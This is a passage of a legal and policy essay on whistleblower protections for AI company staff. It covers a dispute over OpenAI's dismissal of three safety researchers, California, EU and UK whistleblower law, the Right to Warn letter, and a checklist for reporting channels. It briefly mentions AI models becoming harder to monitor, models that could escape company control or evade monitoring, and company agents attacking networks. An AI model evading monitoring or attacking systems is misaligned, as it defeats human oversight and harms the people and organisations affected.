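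Twenty House Democrats cited those warnings in a letter to Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. By early December, no reply had become public, and neither side had announced a lawsuit or settlement. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the conduct of the company's agents. The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026), so the case wouldn't decide whether the dismissals were lawful.

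### Whether talking to METR was a protected disclosure

California law almost certainly didn't protect the researchers' disclosures to METR's staff and Greenblatt, even if everything the researchers say is true. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures, and OpenAI's invitation to investigate didn't make METR's staff OpenAI employees. Greenblatt doesn't qualify as a recipient either, whether he was working for METR or Redwood at the time.

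The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, and an outside investigator might fit that description. But the Act probably didn't apply to OpenAI, because the company had not listed its shares.

If OpenAI is right that one of the three gave Greenblatt details of an unreleased model's design, it could lawfully dismiss that person for it and might be able to sue. This would be true even if the design was dangerous and Greenblatt kept the details to himself. If the researcher had instead given the same details in confidence to the Attorney General, reasonably believing that OpenAI was breaking SB 53, the law would have protected both the researcher's job and the disclosure.

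If the researchers are right that they shared nothing confidential and had permission for their contacts, OpenAI treated them unfairly, but American employers can usually dismiss people for mistaken reasons. A company that dismisses someone because it honestly but wrongly suspects a leak to an evaluator hasn't retaliated against a protected disclosure. To win a legal claim, the researchers would have to show that OpenAI was really punishing them for something the law protects.

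### Earlier warnings and proof of motive

The three researchers' internal warnings are the most likely to qualify for whistleblower protection. Korbak says he spent months raising concerns about the loss of monitorability. Balesni discussed a proposal to avoid opaque designs with a board member and a senior executive, and posted Greenblatt's version in a Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. At least some of these recipients had the authority that the statutes require. Given their jobs, all three researchers were probably covered employees under SB 53. Section 1102.5 also protects reports made as part of an employee's job, so OpenAI couldn't defeat a claim by arguing that safety researchers are paid to raise concerns.

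It is less clear whether the warnings said what the law requires. Proposing that companies avoid opaque designs isn't reporting a violation of law. Under SB 53's danger rule, a warning would need to describe a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. If he told his managers that OpenAI was running such a model without any reliable way to detect an attempt to escape the company's control, he would have a reasonable argument. His complaint that METR wouldn't get enough access is weaker, because no law required OpenAI to give METR any. A court would have to read the messages, which the public hasn't seen.

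If one of the warnings qualified, the employee who gave it would still have to show that it contributed to the dismissal. Timing could help, because another section of California's Labor Code creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of certain protected conduct, which probably includes reports under section 1102.5. For a dismissal on 1 October, that period would start on 3 July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

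The best evidence of motive would be what the investigators and executives wrote to one another before the decision. A judge or jury would also compare the three with the other people OpenAI questioned. If OpenAI kept some who had also used Signal with outsiders but had said nothing about safety, its explanation would look like a pretext. The lack of written reasons would also count against OpenAI, but less heavily, because many employers avoid putting reasons in writing.

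Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. It had a real leak to investigate, and its staff had criticised it openly for months. According to thezvi, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI had tolerated such criticism, a jury might doubt that it later dismissed him for his opinions.

Wang's case should be the easiest to check. Email logs would show how often she opened the executive's messages, and her own report would show how quickly she told the executive. The Signal chats may be impossible to check if both sides' copies have disappeared. That could hurt OpenAI more than the researchers at trial, because OpenAI would have the heavier burden of proof once the researchers had shown that a protected warning contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI could still defend the dismissals by citing the use of an unapproved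 app, if it had a clear rule against this and enforced it against other people.

The absence of a lawsuit so far means little, because an employee generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5. A charge to the National Labor Relations Board, claiming that OpenAI punished the three for acting together over working conditions, would be due by about 1 April 2027.

### Secrecy and the fear of speaking

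OpenAI has good reasons to control its secrets. Rivals could copy a new model design, and a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to protect information can lose trade secret rights in it. On 13 October, the Justice Department announced the arrest of a former OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Safety researchers can have the same interest in secrecy. The three wrote that the article about Astra had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limit designs that humans can't monitor.

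But policing conversations may not be the best protection. In the same Indian Express account, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, and that staff had complained about lax security for years. Restricting who can see a design protects it from both spies and researchers who talk too freely, without making anyone afraid to answer an evaluator's question.

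The researchers' main argument is about the people still at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

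This evidence is thin because it comes from people in dispute with the company, and nobody has surveyed the staff. The reasoning is still persuasive, whether or not the three were innocent. Employees who know that OpenAI dismissed colleagues for sharing information, but don't know what the information was, will probably avoid far more conversations than the rules forbid. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing anyone's dismissal by publishing the rules it expects staff to follow.

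### What a written permission would need to say

Most of the disputed points in this case concern things that OpenAI could have written down in advance. A permission for staff to speak to evaluators would need to cover at least the following:

1. It should name the evaluator and everyone working for it, including contractors. Greenblatt worked for Redwood, then helped METR under contract, and has since joined METR. An employee could easily lose track of which conversations with him were authorised.
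2. It should let staff discuss the company's conduct as well as its models, including skipped tests, pressure from managers and their own doubts. They should not need a manager's approval for each conversation or have to report it afterwards.
3. It should list the secrets that staff must not share, specifically enough for someone to apply the list in the middle of a conversation. "Sensitive information" is too vague. Anthropic's exclusion of model architectures is clearer, but a design can also determine whether humans can monitor a model. The permission should therefore name someone who may hear about an excluded secret when it bears on a risk, such as one cleared evaluator or a member of the board's safety committee.
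4. It should specify which messaging apps staff may use and who keeps the messages. The evaluator could store them for a fixed period, which would keep them from managers but preserve evidence if someone later alleged a leak.
5. It should protect honest mistakes that employees report promptly. OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of these, so it would lose little by promising it.
6. Before dismissing anyone over such a conversation, the company should give them the allegation in writing, let them answer it, and have someone outside their chain of command decide.
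7. It should promise not to retaliate, including through equity or a contractor's fees, and state that staff can enforce the promise in court. Otherwise it may be no more binding than an ordinary company policy.
8. It should preserve the right to report to authorities and lawyers, and include the notice of trade secret immunity. Any later restriction should apply only to conversations that take place after the company has announced it.

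Under these terms, the engineer could tell METR about the missing test without guessing whether the conversation was allowed. A dispute like Korbak's would depend on whether he had revealed a listed secret or used the wrong app, and the stored messages would probably show if he had done either.

In California, written permission to talk to an evaluator would still be only a contractual promise and wouldn't make the conversation a protected disclosure. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 treats a worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure her employer has authorised as if she had reported to her employer. Written permission in London could therefore make the conversation a protected disclosure, provided that what she said met the Act's other conditions. California's legislators could add a similar provision to SB 53.

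## Tests for deciding that existing channels are inadequate

Under European and British law, an employee who reports a danger and gets no useful answer can take it to a journalist or a safety group and keep her legal protection if she meets certain tests. Most of the American laws that cover AI staff have no such test. They list acceptable recipients, which never include journalists, however badly the company handled her first report.

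The engineer who found the missing test can go to a regulator in the EU, or to the Attorney General in California, without showing that anything is wrong with her company's channel. She has to meet a test for inadequate channels only if she wants to take her concern beyond those authorities.

### Going public under the EU Directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. Article 15, *Public Disclosures*, sets out four grounds for making information public, and a person needs to meet only one. Public disclosure can include telling a journalist, an elected official or a civil society organisation, so an engineer in Dublin who told a safety nonprofit about a missing test would probably need one of these grounds.

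Failure to act in time is the slowest test to meet. It applies if an employee has reported to a public authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline for feedback. An unanswered report to the company isn't enough. Suppose she reports internally on 1 February 2027, hears nothing useful by 8 May and goes to the authority on 10 May. She would then have to wait until about 10 August, or 10 November if the authority can justify taking six months. If she had gone straight to the authority on 1 February, the wait could have ended around 1 May. An employee who expects her company to stall therefore has a reason to report to both on the same day.

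The authority doesn't have to agree with the person who made the report. National law may let it close a case about a clearly minor breach if it explains why, and a court would probably accept that decision as appropriate action.

She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. Someone who saw her company's agents breaking into a hospital's network would have a good case. The engineer's case is harder, because the missing test was supposed to show whether the model is dangerous. The word "may" means she doesn't have to prove that the danger exists, but she would still want stronger evidence than an empty field in a database, such as earlier signs that the model evaded monitoring, or a plan to publish its weights, which nobody could undo.

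The other two grounds are a risk of retaliation and a low prospect that anyone will effectively address the breach. Both concern what would happen if she reported to an authority. If she fears only her manager's reaction to an internal report, the Directive lets her go to the regulator instead. Its examples of a low prospect are cases where someone might conceal or destroy evidence and cases where the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. An authority that merely lacks AI experts probably doesn't qualify, but the examples aren't exhaustive, and a court might decide otherwise if nobody at the authority could understand the report.

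If the engineer meets one of these conditions, her company can't enforce a confidentiality agreement against her for revealing what she reasonably believed was necessary to expose the breach, even if that included trade secrets. She also isn't liable for how she obtained the records, unless obtaining them was a crime in itself. These protections don't cover any unrelated secrets she reveals. Member states must penalise people who knowingly publish false information.

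Article 15 doesn't apply to people who go directly to the press under a national law on freedom of expression. They have to meet the conditions in that law instead.

### Sections 43G and 43H in Britain

Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* sets stricter requirements for a worker's disclosure as the audience widens. To tell her employer, she must reasonably believe that her information tends to show one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. To tell a prescribed person, meaning a regulator that ministers have designated for the subject, she must also reasonably believe that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true.

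Section 43G covers disclosures to almost anyone else, including journalists, researchers and campaign groups. The worker must have the same belief that the information is substantially true. She must not act for personal gain, so selling the story to a newspaper would cost her the protection. She must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person.
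- Ministers have prescribed nobody for the subject, and she reasonably believes that evidence is likely to disappear if she tells her employer.
- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. An employment tribunal would consider whom she told, how serious the failure was and whether it was continuing. It would also ask whether she broke a duty of confidentiality her employer owed to someone else. If she had reported the failure before, it would look at what the recipient did, or might reasonably have done, and whether she had followed the company's procedure.

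Section 43G has no waiting period. In principle the engineer could tell her manager on Monday and a researcher on Tuesday, but a tribunal would ask what she could reasonably expect the company to do in a day. This flexibility helps if the danger is growing. Otherwise it is risky, because she finds out whether she waited long enough only after she has told the researcher.

Section 43H removes the three conditions if the failure is exceptionally serious. The worker doesn't need to have told anyone else first or to fear punishment. She must still reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true, seek no personal gain and act reasonably, especially in her choice of recipient. The tribunal decides whether the failure really is exceptionally serious, and the worker's sincere belief that it is isn't enough. Knowingly letting a model help strangers make a nerve agent would surely qualify.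 Skipping a test might not, particularly if the company ran it later and the model passed.

The Act covers failures to comply with a legal obligation, including obligations under another country's law. If skipping the test breaks California's SB 53, an engineer in London could rely on that breach in a British tribunal, although Britain has no equivalent law. Britain also has no general AI regulator, so she might find that ministers have prescribed nobody to receive her concern. In that case, she could go straight to an outsider if she reasonably feared that evidence would disappear.

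The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* originally required the worker to act in good faith. Parliament dropped that condition in 2013, so a grudge no longer defeats a claim, although it can reduce the compensation. A government review in July 2025 found that people often saw two of the remaining terms, "reasonable belief" and "public interest", as vague and subjective, according to the law firm BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*. The *Employment Law Guide 2026*, from the law firm Doyle Clayton, warns that the law protects disclosures to the press or on social media only in limited circumstances.

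### The Right to Warn letter

In the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, current and former AI company employees asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
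3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, staff should be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and the signatories accept that staff should use that process first once it does. The signatories consider a process adequate if it reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published policy describes an anonymous channel to all three. By the signatories' standard, staff at both companies could therefore go public today, although the principles bind only companies that adopt them.

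The signatories didn't define when a process has failed. One of them, former OpenAI employee William Saunders, gives examples from an invented company in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. The company's policy gives it 30 days to say how it will address a concern. An employee waits 30 days, hears nothing and talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. Saunders approves of her, but not of a colleague who ignores the process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

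He also describes a bad channel, a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and bury anything embarrassing. He proposes sending each report to every director and suitable outsiders at the same time. The independent organisation could then announce, without revealing details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

Saunders reads the fourth principle as covering all confidential information connected with a concern, including intellectual property. Companies would find that very hard to accept, with some justification, since the engineer can say that her company skipped a test without publishing the model's design.

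### How the tests compare

The table also includes the inaccessibility exception from American labour law, which concerns outsiders who want to reach employees.

| Test | What triggers it | Who must prove what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: no action in time | She reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline | She shows a qualifying disclosure and a harm. The employer must justify the harm | Protection from retaliation, and from liability for necessary disclosures |
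| EU: danger | Reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger | As above | As above, with no earlier report needed |
| EU: retaliation or poor prospects | Reasonable grounds to expect either if she reports to an authority | As above | As above, with no earlier report needed |
| UK section 43G | An earlier report, expected punishment, or likely loss of evidence where nobody is prescribed | She shows that she met every condition. The employer must usually show its reason for the treatment | Protection from dismissal and other harm. Contract terms forbidding the disclosure are void |
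| UK section 43H | An exceptionally serious failure | As under section 43G, and the failure must really be that serious | As under section 43G |
| Right to Warn | No adequate anonymous process, or one that has failed | Unspecified | The company promises not to retaliate, if it has adopted the principles |
| US inaccessibility exception | Organisers can't reach employees by reasonable means away from the workplace | The union has a heavy burden | The Labor Board weighs both sides' interests and may order the employer to admit organisers |

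The EU's test is the most predictable because it uses deadlines, but it can be very slow. A British worker may be able to speak much sooner, though a tribunal may later disagree with her timing. The letter would let staff speak soonest, but it gives nobody a claim in court.

### Whether a safety group could use the labour-law exception

Suppose a safety group asks to enter an AI company's San Francisco office. It wants to tell staff about their legal rights and ask them whether the company has skipped any tests. When the company refuses, the group argues that the company's staff are inaccessible.

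The argument would almost certainly fail under *Lechmere*, because the group can write to staff at home, contact them on social media or advertise. Questions about models also have little to do with organising, and under *Caesars* the company could refuse the use of its email.

The deeper problem is that the exception depends on whether a message can reach employees, while a watchdog needs employees to be free to answer. If the safety group messaged 300 engineers, nearly all of them might read the message but not reply, because they have signed confidentiality agreements and remember what happened to the three researchers at OpenAI. A union in that position would at least have delivered its information, but the safety group would have learned nothing from the engineers.

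In *Lechmere*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a union's lack of success may be relevant to whether it has reasonable access. Justice White's dissent is more relevant to the watchdog's problem because he wanted actual communication, not just notice, but his concern was what employees could learn from organisers. Labour law has never given organisers a matching right to learn from employees.

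Even if the group won, the exception would give it the wrong remedy. The group could enter the car park, but the people there would still be afraid to talk. They would need the company's permission or a law that protected their answers. The silence is also hard to interpret, since some of the 300 may have nothing to report and others may dislike the group.

### The case for a strict rule

The company could reply that property rights and secrecy justify a strict rule. Its offices contain unreleased models and designs worth a great deal to a rival or a foreign government. Employees can vote against a union they don't want, but anyone can found a safety group, and nobody elects its leaders. If the law gave every such group a right of entry, the company would have to vet them all, and one mistake in vetting could expose a model.

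These are good reasons to keep the group out of the building, but much weaker reasons to stop an engineer from answering its message from home, because nobody is then entering the company's property. The company can still object on grounds of secrecy. That objection is stronger for details of a model's architecture, which a rival might pay for, than for the fact that the company skipped a promised test, which would be embarrassing but almost useless to a rival.

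The law can also protect secrets by restricting what recipients do with them. Under the EU Directive, authorities that receive trade secrets in a report may not use or disclose them beyond what proper follow-up requires. A safety group has no such duty unless it accepts one by contract. This is a fair reason to prefer a regulator, or an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement, to a group that has not signed one.

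### A checklist for judging a channel

The six questions below draw on the laws, the letter and the labour-law analogy, but none of those sources contains the whole list.

1. Reach: can the person with the concern use the channel, and can the recipient ask her questions? *Lechmere* covers only the delivery of a message. A hotline that excludes contractors fails for a contractor, even if it works perfectly for employees.
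2. Confidentiality: will her identity stay with the people who need it? The EU Directive also protects details from which someone could deduce her identity, which matters when only four people use a database. The letter's signatories wanted anonymity that staff could verify for themselves.
3. Independence: could the recipient have made the decision she is reporting? The Directive requires an impartial person to follow up, and Saunders objects to any channel that a single director can block.
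4. Speed: will somebody act before the harm occurs? A legal deadline is only an outer limit. Three months is no help if the company plans to release the model next week.
5. Power to act: can the recipient order the test or stop the model, or pass the report to someone who can? This is also why Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to escalate their findings.
6. Protection afterwards: will she keep her job, her equity and her chance of working elsewhere in the industry? Section 43G lets a worker go elsewhere if she reasonably expects her employer to punish her.

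If the answer to one of the six questions is "no", the person raising the concern has a reason to move to the least public recipient for whom all six answers are "yes". A single "no" doesn't by itself justify going public. If the channel fails on independence or protection, she shouldn't have to try it first, because doing so could expose her or warn the person responsible. But she can usually find out that a channel is too slow only by using it and waiting.

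The checklist is a guide to what is sensible, and it doesn't change what the law protects.

### The skipped test in three companies

Suppose the engineer reports the missing test on 1 February 2027 at each of three companies that differ only in their channels. As before, assume that skipping the test was a breach at all three.

| | Working channel | Slow channel | Channel run by the accused executive |
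|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | No: he could recognise her from the details |
| Independence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speed | Test run within 16 days | No decision by 8 May | Perhaps very fast, if he wants to close the file |
| Power to act | Yes | Yes, but unused | Yes, including power to do nothing |
| Protection afterwards | Enforceable written promise | Enforceable written promise | Doubtful: he influences her pay and promotion |

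At the first company, a compliance officer outside the research division replies on 3 February. Two days later she suspends internal use of the model, and on 17 February she tells the engineer that the model has passed the missing test. The engineer could still tell a regulator that she thinks the test was too easy. But she would have little chance of justifying going to a newspaper about the omission, because the company has taken appropriate action in the EU's sense, a British tribunal would give its response great weight, and Saunders would expect her to let a fair and responsive process work.

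The second company acknowledges her report promptly and then tells her each month that the review continues. Her colleagues go on using the model. On Saunders' 30-day example, she could speak to a reporter on 3 March, because the company still hasn't told her how it will address the problem. In London, her report to the company meets one of the section 43G conditions immediately, and each further week of use makes a wider disclosure look more reasonable. In Dublin, if she waits until 10 May to approach an authority, she can't go public before August on the grounds of delay alone. In San Francisco, she can tell the Attorney General on any of these dates, but the whistleblower laws never protect her for telling the reporter.

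Those dates are far apart for the same failure. The slow channel fails the checklist's speed test well before 8 May, because the model is already in use and somebody could look up a missing result in an afternoon. She should go to a regulator after a week or two, and to the reporter only if the regulator also does nothing.

At the third company, the head of research receives all safety reports, and the employee suspects that he decided to skip the test. She can't prove this and shouldn't have to, because his authority to make that decision is enough to make the channel inadequate. A more cautious company would let her report to a director outside his division.

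The letter's signatories wouldn't regard his channel as adequate, so they would leave her free to go public. British law might also allow this if she reasonably expected him to punish her. EU law would have her go to an authority first, unless she had grounds to believe he would destroy the records before it could obtain them. The EU approach seems right here because a competent regulator would do well on all six questions, so she doesn't yet need to go to the press. She would if the model were about to cause serious harm and the regulator couldn't act in time.

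### Objections to an easy bypass

The Council of the European Union wanted member states to encourage internal reporting because it helps resolve risks early and effectively. This is a serious objection to making it easy for staff to bypass internal channels. The engineer's company could stop using the model within an hour, while a regulator might need weeks just to understand the report. If staff routinely reported outside the company first, managers would learn of problems too late to fix them quietly, and might respond by letting fewer people see test records.

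People don't seem to behave that way, at least in the experience of the journalist who wrote about AI whistleblowing for Transformer. His sources usually went to the media as a last resort, after raising a concern informally more than once and then trying an official channel. He meets only the people who eventually come to him, so this is weak evidence about everyone else. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told him that companies often improve their internal channels when a country passes whistleblower protections. Koch campaigns for such protections and the article cites no data for the claim, but it is plausible, because a manager has a reason to respond promptly to an employee who could take the concern to a regulator.

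The objection is therefore stronger against going to the press than against going to a regulator. A regulator can question the company and still leave it time to fix the problem, which a front-page story usually doesn't allow.

Leaks of secrets are a harder problem. An employee may misjudge which details are sensitive, and nobody can take them back once she has published them. The EU's rule that the disclosure must be necessary, and the British rule that it must be reasonable to tell that particular recipient, both limit the damage, but a court applies them after the leak. Clear advice beforehand would help more, and the Directive requires member states to make free, independent advice available on procedures and remedies. A lawyer could tell the engineer to describe the missing test but leave out the architecture.

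Making existing channels easy to bypass might also encourage mistaken alarms. Each legal test protects someone who was wrong if her belief was reasonable. That is deliberate, because few people would warn anyone if they had to be certain. But if the engineer told a newspaper about the missing test and the result turned up in another team's folder, the correction would reach fewer readers than the accusation.

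An employee who can't find a model's test result can easily reduce the risk of a mistaken report by first asking a trusted colleague where it is. If another team misfiled it, she has nothing to report. If the colleague doesn't know either, her report will be better founded. Making her wait months for the company's formal answer would catch few additional mistakes, and her colleagues would be using the untested model in the meantime.
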